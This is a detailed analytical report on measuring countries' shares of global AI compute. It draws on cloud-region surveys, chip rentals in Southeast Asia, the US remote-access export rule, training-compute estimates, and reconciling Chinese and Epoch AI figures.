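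The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, worked with the Oxford team to turn the census into a regular statistic. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a version covering nine providers that together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. The OECD has since automated the collection with software that queries the providers' interfaces for the chips in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region that may contain one or more data centers. The automated version covers seven providers, including Baidu, and a much longer list of chips, including TPUs and Nvidia's B300. Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave have yet to be added.

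The OECD assigns every chip to one of four tiers and every zone to the tier of its best chip. A zone with a few A100s and a zone full of B300s are both in the top tier, although a B300 is many times faster. The published "shares" divide a country's zones in one tier by all its zones, so a country whose only zone is in the top tier scores 100%. Dividing by the world's zones instead would give the country's share of zones, but not its share of chips.

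For estimating national compute, these surveys are therefore most useful as a check on whether a country has any modern chips for rent. They can show that an estimate of zero is wrong, but not how much compute the country has.

### Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia

Since 2022, Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced American chips directly. They reportedly turned to Southeast Asia, where data centers could legally operate the chips and lease out their computing power (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to restrict the practice, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

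The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether it diverted chips to China.

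The two suspicions affect national shares differently. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, the chips count as Chinese only when computing is assigned to the user's country. If someone moved the chips to China, China is also the host country, and an estimate based on deliveries to Malaysia is wrong. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed's founder, but that doesn't establish where Megaspeed's own chips are.

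Figures for Malaysia's total capacity cannot replace records of who rents computing there. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That exceeds the total power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide dataset, so it is very unlikely to describe only equipment that is now running. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. He said that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." An analyst who assigned half of the 23,500 megawatts to Chinese users would be relying on one anonymous source for the fraction and on a total that includes future demand.

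The 473-megawatt DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia has around 1.4% of the world's AI compute, assuming chips of average efficiency and Epoch's 46% coverage. If Chinese companies rented an entire campus of this size, China's share by user would be more than a percentage point above the roughly 10% it hosts. Renting several such campuses would make the difference substantial.

### The American rule on remote access

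A new American rule changed the legal position of these rentals when it took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

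The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. For H100s,

- TPP per chip: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Running 760 H100s takes about 1.1 megawatts at 1.47 kilowatts per chip, the figure in Epoch's estimate for Microsoft's San Antonio site. The rule therefore applies to facilities far smaller than a modern AI campus. Splitting the work among buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers" that share resources as a single system, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

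A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this license, but it still has to consider the first part of the rule before renting them to a Chinese customer.

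Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they fail to get one and end the rentals, China's share by user country will fall even though no chips have moved. An estimate for December 2026 could therefore be out of date within three months. Estimates for earlier dates are easier to defend, since a past rental belongs in the user's total whether or not it was legal. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

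The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, from the license requirement. These systems can use large numbers of AI chips, so adding up the licenses would understate the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Foreign-run data centers and the Gulf

American companies also run a large part of the computing in other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded who operated each project, meaning who ran the site or provided cloud services from it.

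| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

The gap between 18% and 48% arises because American companies operate the more expensive projects. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies accounted for 56% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because the chips in most projects are undisclosed.

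The true share could be well above 48%, because no operator is known for 36% of the investment. If all of those operators were American, the share would be 84%. The sample is also skewed, because researchers began by asking a search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects," and China publishes little about its sites. Operators also don't always own the chips. Equinix, which the study lists as an American operator, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. The 48% is therefore better evidence of American legal reach abroad than of American ownership.

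The available sources differ widely on the Gulf states. In the October 2023 census, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with any of the five Nvidia chips, and Saudi Arabia had one region with V100s. TRG Datacenters ranked the same two countries second and third in the world by counting unbuilt campuses. The census was too early and too narrow to include private AI campuses, so neither source is a sound basis for estimating a share in 2026.

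As those campuses open, attributing them by owner will depend on who bought the chips. The buyer may be neither the company that built the campus nor the developer that leases it.

Export rules for the Gulf also differ from those for Southeast Asia. The November rule restores older license requirements for several groups of countries, including one that has long contained the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The exemption for companies with American headquarters applies to the five newly added countries, so an American cloud company may need a license to bring chips into Riyadh but could bring the same chips into Malaysia by filing reports. License decisions could affect how much of the planned Gulf capacity receives chips.

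### Evidence about who uses the chips

Cloud providers have the best records of which countries their users are in. A provider knows which chips each customer reserved and for how long, and it usually has a billing address. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether providers could verify customers' identities, keep records of their computing use and broadly classify their work. With such records from every large provider, an analyst could total computing use by the country where each customer is headquartered.

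Even with complete records, an estimate could divide rented chips among countries by the capacity each reserves or by the computing each does. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10,000 H100s. A Chinese customer reserves 6,000 and runs them half the time, while American customers reserve 4,000 and run them 90% of the time. The Chinese customer has 60% of the capacity but does 45% of the computing (3,000 of the 6,600 H100s running on average). The capacity share is comparable with other national shares of the compute stock, which also include idle chips.

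Identifying the users is harder, because a customer may be a reseller, and the reseller's customer may be a subsidiary with a foreign parent. The November rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the embargoed countries indirectly owns or controls them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers with these ties from the rest. If they do, their records will come close to a count of Chinese users.

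Almost none of this reaches the public, because customers and providers both want to hide their capacity from competitors. Outsiders have to work from fragments:

- **Contracts and company filings** reveal some large leases. They tend to give a dollar value or a number of megawatts, and they cover mainly companies that have to report to investors.
- **Announcements by developers** identify the main tenant of many large campuses. The sites in Epoch's data center dataset that lack a named user are unlikely to be a random selection, since a tenant with something to hide won't issue a press release.
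- **Government records** now include license applications and monthly reports under the American rule. Officials rarely publish such records, although the House committee's release of chip approvals for China in November 2026 shows that some do come out.

Governments could require more disclosure. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway already requires data center operators to register and disclose basic details of their capabilities and workloads. They expect other governments to follow, and think the current secrecy conflicts with the public interest now that governments want to regulate AI through its hardware. Until more governments require this disclosure, estimates by user country will be most reliable for a handful of large AI developers and least reliable for companies that rent quietly through intermediaries.

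### Who controls a rented chip

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the country hosting a data center has the strongest legal position. Every state, however small, can enforce its laws on its own territory, and a data center is too large to hide or move quickly. For example, a host government could require an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training begins. Another government that wanted the same audit would have to enforce its law abroad, where the host might resist.

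Richardson and colleagues consider this incomplete when a foreign company runs the site, because international law also allows a state to claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can issue warrants for data that American companies hold in any country, and Chinese intelligence law may have a similar reach. The operator could also act for its home government by keeping records of customers or refusing to serve some of them. A country that builds data centers for independence may therefore still be subject to a foreign government's influence over the company that runs them.

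The operator also has technical advantages over the host government, which can seize servers but can't necessarily read what is on them. For this reason, S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats encryption and control of the keys as crucial. A customer who holds the keys can keep data from both the host and the cloud company. Cloud and chip companies now sell "sovereign" services meant to give customers more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

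Richardson and colleagues emphasize that neither kind of legal claim guarantees control. Control depends on whether the government can enforce its claim, whether the company cooperates and what agreements the governments have with each other. The host country can cut the electricity, which no foreign court can do, but this only stops the computing. To run the site for its own purposes, the host would need the operator's staff and software, or replacements for both.

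The chip supplier's government has a third kind of power. The US government claims authority over American chips even when a foreign company has built them into its own product, and even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. A Malaysian data center with a Singaporean owner may therefore need American permission to change who uses its chips. The rule's stated penalty for continuing an existing service without a license is "future export restrictions," which would leave the installed chips running.

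The threat is still serious. The world's compute stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a country that had 3% of it and received no new chips would have 0.9% a year later. Chinese suppliers might fill part of the gap.

In the Megaspeed case, all these powers were used to the same end. The United States put the company and six related entities on its trade blacklist on November 24, 2026. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. By December 3 DayOne had ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Washington chose the targets but relied on the Malaysian government and a private landlord to act inside Malaysia. Malaysia had its own reasons to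 cooperate, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing under the November rule. A host government willing to accept those penalties could have let the tenant stay.

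## Inferring compute from training runs

Companies that rent AI chips seldom disclose how many they use, but some publish details of the models they train on them. Researchers use these details to estimate a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts usually credit a model to its developer's country, wherever the chips were, so national totals come closest to measuring shares of compute by where the companies using the chips are based.

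### Two formulas for training compute

For a language model, researchers can count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are for making a prediction, when the chip multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N includes only those.

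Researchers can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. It is around 30% to 50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and networks, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. An earlier guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilization.

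The two formulas can agree closely. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1,720,320 Nvidia A100 chip-hours. With 40% utilization, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware, which is 8% less.

### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about one model to check both formulas. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s.

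- training compute: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- maximum at peak speed: 2,788,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- utilization: 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33%
- duration: 2,788,000 hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The chip time includes 124,000 hours that DeepSeek spent after the main run, teaching the model to handle longer texts and refining its answers. Excluding those hours, utilization was 35% and the run took 54 days.

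The 33% is normal for a large run, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. If the company had reported 500 chips for the same 57 days, those chips would have needed to run at 136% of their 16-bit peak.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes faster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s, which would put utilization at only 22%. An analyst who knew the chip time but not the number of tokens, and assumed 40% utilization of the 8-bit peak, would have estimated 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the operation count.

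None of this shows how many chips DeepSeek had. The same chip time could have come from 1,024 chips in 113 days or 8,192 in 14 days. Spread over a year, it would have used an average of only 318 chips. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is the chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, and it excludes earlier research and experiments. Pilz and colleagues found 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, almost 15 times the number of chips in the V3 cluster.

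### Models with few published details

DeepSeek-V3 is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's database gives training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, the number of chips for 860, and utilization for only 63.

When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch can estimate training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, because they do extra computing when they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

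Few of the largest models have precise estimates. Epoch identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated nine estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative, and gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones. None of the high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three of the four Chinese models have high-precision estimates, compared with six of the 26 American ones, so missing information affects the American total much more than the Chinese one.

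Disclosure has since worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies revealed least about. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, someone had almost certainly trained a larger model by then without publishing enough for others to estimate its compute.

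### National distributions of large training runs

Epoch AI assigns a model to a country if all its developers are based there, and labels it "Multinational" if they are based in different countries. It counts an international company as based in the country of its headquarters, even if the researchers who built the model work elsewhere.

Others apply different rules to the same data. If a French company and an American university developed a model together, Epoch would call it multinational. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* would count it once for each country. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, would give each country half of the model's training compute.

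Epoch's latest breakdown by country covers models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, up to September 2025. The published table appears to list cumulative totals, because otherwise Britain would have 453 models, more than the United States. Subtracting each total from the next gives 169 models for China, 151 for the United States, 63 multinational, 9 for Britain and 61 for all other countries. The page's caption still lists the American share as over half and China's as a quarter, which probably dates from an earlier version.

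China's lead in this count disappears when the threshold is higher or when larger models are given more weight. The second and third rows of this table use Epoch's list of 33 models, grouped by the developer's home country, and the third row adds up the training compute of the 25 that have an estimate.

| Measure | United States | China | Others and multinational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models above 10²³ FLOP | 33% | 37% | 29% |
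| Number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Total training compute of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 90% | 7% | 3% |

In the first row, xAI's Grok-3 counts the same as a model that took 10²³ FLOP, although it took about 4,600 times as much compute. In the third row, Grok-3 accounts for 37% of the world total. Without it, the American share would be 84% and the Chinese share 11%. The eight models without an estimate are all American, so including them would raise the American share.

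A count of "notable" models gives another distribution. Epoch selects these for technical advances, wide use, citations, historical importance or cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. It counts a model for every country where an author's institution is based. The Stanford HAI web page for the same report lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because Epoch keeps adding models from past years, but the ratio between the two countries is almost the same.

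The AI Index also finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones. It cautions that nobody can fully substantiate this for recent years, because American developers haven't reported their training compute.

### What training totals leave out

AI companies use most of their compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. These figures come from press reports and partly from OpenAI's own projections. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the research and development spending, or about 7% of the combined total. The rest of the research and development spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

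The fraction also differs between companies. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs | Spending on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
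| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on compute for research and development, but less on final training runs. Ranking the two by the compute used to train their published models would therefore put them in the wrong order. The estimates have wide error margins and cover slightly different periods, so the reversal may not be real. But the same problem could affect comparisons between countries if the companies in one experiment more or serve more users than those in another.

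A company's flagship models can also suggest that its compute is shrinking when it is growing. OpenAI had roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But it probably trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

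Many owners of AI chips don't train large published models. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute were probably using less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It suggests that much of the rest was running recommender systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, biology and robotics.

A national total of training compute is also hard to match to a place or a date. Estimators have to use some arbitrary rule to divide the compute from joint projects between countries, and a model trained on rented chips abroad isn't evidence of chips in the developer's own country. Training totals add up work done over several years, so they don't measure the stock of chips on any one day.

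For these reasons, the 90% and 7% in the table of national distributions are poor estimates of the American and Chinese shares of AI compute. They imply that the United States has 13 times as much as China, while Epoch's customs-based shares imply about seven times as much. The training data can't show whether the difference comes from how Chinese companies use their chips, from the choice of models, or from errors in the estimates.

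### Setting a minimum and testing other estimates

A training run does prove that its developer had access to a certain amount of compute. The number of chips must have been at least

minimum chips = C ÷ (t × p × u)

where C is the training compute, t is the longest time the run could have taken, p is the peak speed of one chip, and u is the highest plausible utilization. A longer time or higher utilization lowers the result, which makes the minimum safer.

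Training Saudi Aramco's Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training lasted no more than a year at 50% utilization, the company needed at least 700 H100s, or half as many if it trained with 8-bit numbers. The October 2023 census of cloud regions found nothing better than V100s for rent in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi developer therefore had access to far more computing than the census suggests, although the chips could have been in another country.

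For large countries, the minimum is too low to be useful. Grok 4 implies at least 32,000 H100s by the same calculation, which is about 2% of what six American companies reportedly had at the end of 2024. The four Chinese models in the list of 33 took 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which 5,400 H100s could have done in a year. IDC's estimate of China's computing power at the end of 2024 equals about 730,000 H100s. The four training runs are consistent with that estimate, but would be equally consistent with an estimate half or twice as large.

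Training estimates can provide a better test of a single cluster, as long as they don't depend on the number of chips in it. To estimate OpenAI's spending on GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed that training took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of the Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 30% utilization, that would be 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using this range to confirm the number of chips at Goodyear would be circular, because the range is calculated from an assumed number of chips.

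The list of 33 models has a separate estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently based on its test scores. This is below the entire range estimated from hardware. If the test-score estimate is too low by the method's average factor of 2.2, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the bottom of the hardware range. This is weak evidence that OpenAI used fewer chips, or trained for less time, than the higher assumptions imply.

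## Why published shares disagree and how to combine them

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 33%, and those for the United States run from 43% to 90%. Most of the spread comes from differences in date, unit and counting rule, so it makes sense to account for those before deciding whose data are better.

The 33% comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), or CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. It publishes world shares in *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书*, a yearly report on computing power. Nearly all the other recent figures go back to Epoch AI.

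### The latest shares side by side

| Source | Date | United States | China | Others | Unit | Country rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | Added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | Computing power | Host | World supply of AI chips |
| 何, citing Epoch AI | Added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | Computing power | Host | World supply of AI chips |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | – | 29% (all other owners) | H100-equivalents | Owner | Chips from five large designers |
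| Europe 2031, from Epoch's owner data | 2026 | – | 11% | – | Gigawatts | Owner | Same as above |
| Europe 2031, from Epoch's owner data | 2026 | – | 5% | – | H100-equivalents | Owner | Same as above |
| Epoch AI, list of clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Peak speed | Host | 10–20% of the world's AI clusters |
| Epoch AI, largest training runs | To mid-2025 | 90% | 7% | 3% | Training operations | Developer's home | 25 models |
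| CAICT, AI servers only | End of 2023 | 43% | 33% | 24% | Speed, converted to 32-bit | Buyer's location, apparently | Six years of server shipments |
| CAICT, all computing | End of 2023 | 41% | 31% | Europe 15%, Japan 4%, rest 9% | Speed, converted to 32-bit | Buyer's location, apparently | Six years of server shipments, plus supercomputers |

The American figures in the first three rows are close, but the 71% counts only five American owners. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, apparently for the end of 2025. Using that total, adding xAI and CoreWeave raises the American share by owner about 8 points, to at least 79%. Epoch described xAI's chips as around 3% of Nvidia's sales, which implied a larger world total, so shares calculated from 17.1 million may be somewhat too high.

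The estimates for China differ much more. CAICT's 33% is more than three times Epoch's 10%, and what Chinese agencies count helps explain the gap.

### How CAICT measures computing power

CAICT sorts computing power by type of machine. General computing comes from servers with ordinary processors, "intelligent" computing from servers with GPUs or other chips that speed up AI, and supercomputing from large scientific machines. CAICT measures general computing at 32-bit precision, intelligent computing at 16-bit and supercomputing at 64-bit, then converts everything to 32-bit precision to get a total. The results are in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

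| End of 2023 | World | China | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 497 | 140 | 28% | 36% |
| Intelligent | 875 | 289 | 33% | 43% |
| Supercomputing | 25 | 5 | 20% | 54% |
| Total | 1,397 | 435 | 31% | 41% |

The 31% is a share of all computing, and about a third of China's total comes from servers without AI chips, so the 33% is the closer match to AI compute. CAICT doesn't give its factor for converting 16-bit speeds to 32 bits. The factor doesn't affect the 33% if CAICT used the same one for every country, but it does affect how much weight AI servers get in the total.

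For intelligent computing, CAICT uses this formula:

computing power = Σ over the last six years (AI servers shipped that year × average computing power of an AI server that year)

A server from 2018 therefore counts in full at the end of 2023 and drops out a year later, whether or not it is still in use. Chinese customers received about 1.14 million AI servers in those six years, so the average after the conversion is 254 trillion FLOP/s per server. That is about a quarter of the 16-bit speed of a single H100, and a modern AI server usually has eight such chips, so the total must include many old or weak machines.

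The formula also doesn't specify whether the average is for Chinese servers or for the whole world. In CAICT's market data for 2023, China accounted for 28% of the world's AI servers (330,000 of 1.18 million) but only 20% of the spending ($9.4 billion of $47 billion). An AI server in China cost about $28,000 on average, compared with $44,000 elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different market research firms, but the cheaper servers probably had fewer or slower chips, so CAICT's Chinese share is too high if it multiplied Chinese shipments by a world average.

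The shares also do not clearly show which countries host the equipment. Within China, CAICT assigns equipment to provinces by their share of the market. It credits eastern China with 91% of the computing power and ranks Beijing first because many internet companies, banks and technology firms buy servers there. But many of those companies run data centers in Inner Mongolia or Guizhou. If CAICT divides the world the same way, a server that a Chinese company buys for a site in Malaysia could count as Chinese.

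CAICT's estimate of China's share has been fairly stable. The 2022 edition of its report, which Georgetown University's CSET translated into English, put China at 202 EFLOPS, or 33% of the world's total computing power, compared with 435 EFLOPS and 31% in the latest edition in the table.

### The official capacity figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a different statistic, the capacity of the country's computing infrastructure. It reported 230 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision for the end of 2023. CAICT prints that number alongside its own figure of 435 EFLOPS for the same date. The ministry's figure covers data centers and computing centers, while CAICT counts all the equipment that suppliers shipped, wherever it ended up. Dividing the ministry's 230 by CAICT's world total of 1,397 would give China a meaningless 16% share, because the two numbers cover different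 sets of equipment.

More recent announcements give intelligent computing separately. The ministry reported 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% in a year (*China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*). Another agency, the National Data Administration, reported 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, for the end of 2025 (CCPIT, 2026, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*).

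Put together, these numbers show capacity doubling in the second half of 2025 and then growing by only 37% in the first half of 2026. The slowdown may be real, or the two agencies may count different machines. Joining the 230 EFLOPS of 2023 to the 788 of 2025 would be a worse mistake, because the scope changed and the number format probably did too. IDC estimated that China had 725 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI capacity at the end of 2024. The ministry's figure of 788 EFLOPS six months later is close enough to suggest that the ministry also uses 16-bit speeds.

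The number of server racks is no substitute for a measure of AI compute. Gu also gives the ministry's count of 10.85 million standard racks in June 2025. Dividing 788 EFLOPS by that count gives 73 trillion FLOP/s per rack, less than a tenth of one H100's performance, because most of the racks hold ordinary servers.

Official totals can look surprisingly large when compared with an incomplete count. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's figure with China's entries in the TOP500, though it acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. Chinese owners had mostly stopped submitting machines to that list, so the ratio of 6,000 shows how little of China's compute the TOP500 covers and isn't evidence that China has more AI compute than analysts thought.

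The ministry also plans for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. Reaching that from the June 2026 level would take growth of about 40% a year, far below the latest rate of 177%, so the target is probably closer to a minimum than a forecast. An estimate of today's stock should not include it.

### Converting an official figure to H100-equivalents

The figure best suited to conversion is the National Data Administration's for July 2026, because it comes with a number format. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* gives the total at 16-bit precision. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so

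- China's capacity: 2.45 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 2.45 × 10²¹ FLOP/s
- in H100s: 2.45 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 million

If the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it reached about 34 million by the end of July 2026. China's share would then be about 7%. For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives China 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total, assuming that the 1.59 million PFLOPS are also at 16-bit precision.

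So China's own capacity figures, when divided by an outside estimate of the world total, give a share near Epoch's 10% and nowhere near CAICT's 33%. The conversion has several weaknesses, though, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- **Number format.** Epoch's H100-equivalents use 8-bit speeds where a chip has them. If all of China's capacity consisted of chips with no 8-bit mode, the 2.5 million would shrink to 1.2 million.
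- **Advertised speeds.** If data center operators reported the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise instead of dense speeds, the official total would be too high, by a factor of two for Nvidia's chips.
- **Older machines.** Epoch's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. An official count of installed capacity may include earlier chips.
- **Unreported machines.** Owners of smuggled chips have an obvious reason to leave them out of a government survey, which would make the official total too low.

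The gap between CAICT's share and Epoch's then has a fairly simple explanation, which is time. CAICT's 33% describes the end of 2023. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock was 10.9 times larger two years later, so nearly all of it was new. Suppose China really had 33% at first and then took 10% of everything the world added:

(0.33 + 0.10 × 9.9) ÷ 10.9 ≈ 12%

Even if CAICT's figure was correct, China's share could have fallen from a third to an eighth in two years. The 12% is only approximate because the calculation combines CAICT's unit with Epoch's growth rate. A decline is also consistent with later Chinese statements. The academician who put China's share at 21% in September 2026 was ten points below CAICT's 31%, though he may have used a different definition.

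### How chip supply limits hidden capacity

China could still have a large stock of chips that neither its agencies nor outside analysts have found, but the world's chip supply limits its size. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, and 何 notes that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. A company can hide where it keeps a chip, but the sale still appears in the chip designer's revenue. China's hidden stock therefore can't be larger than the part of the world total that nobody has located.

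In symbols,

share = (k + f × (W − L)) ÷ W

where W is the world total, L is the compute that analysts have located in any country, k is the part of L in the country of interest, and f is that country's fraction of the rest.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and analysts have located 8 million of them, including 1 million in China. If China holds between 5% and 20% of the 12 million unlocated ones, it has another 0.6 million to 2.4 million. Its total is then 1.6 million to 3.4 million, or 8% to 17% of the world's compute. With no assumption about the unlocated 12 million, the range would be 5% to 65%.

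Ownership data put a tighter limit on China's share. Of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the five largest American owners hold 71%, and xAI and CoreWeave hold about 8%. That leaves 21%, or 3.6 million, for every other owner, including dozens of smaller American companies and everyone in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. China's share by owner could hardly exceed 21% unless the estimates for the American companies are too high or the world total is too low.

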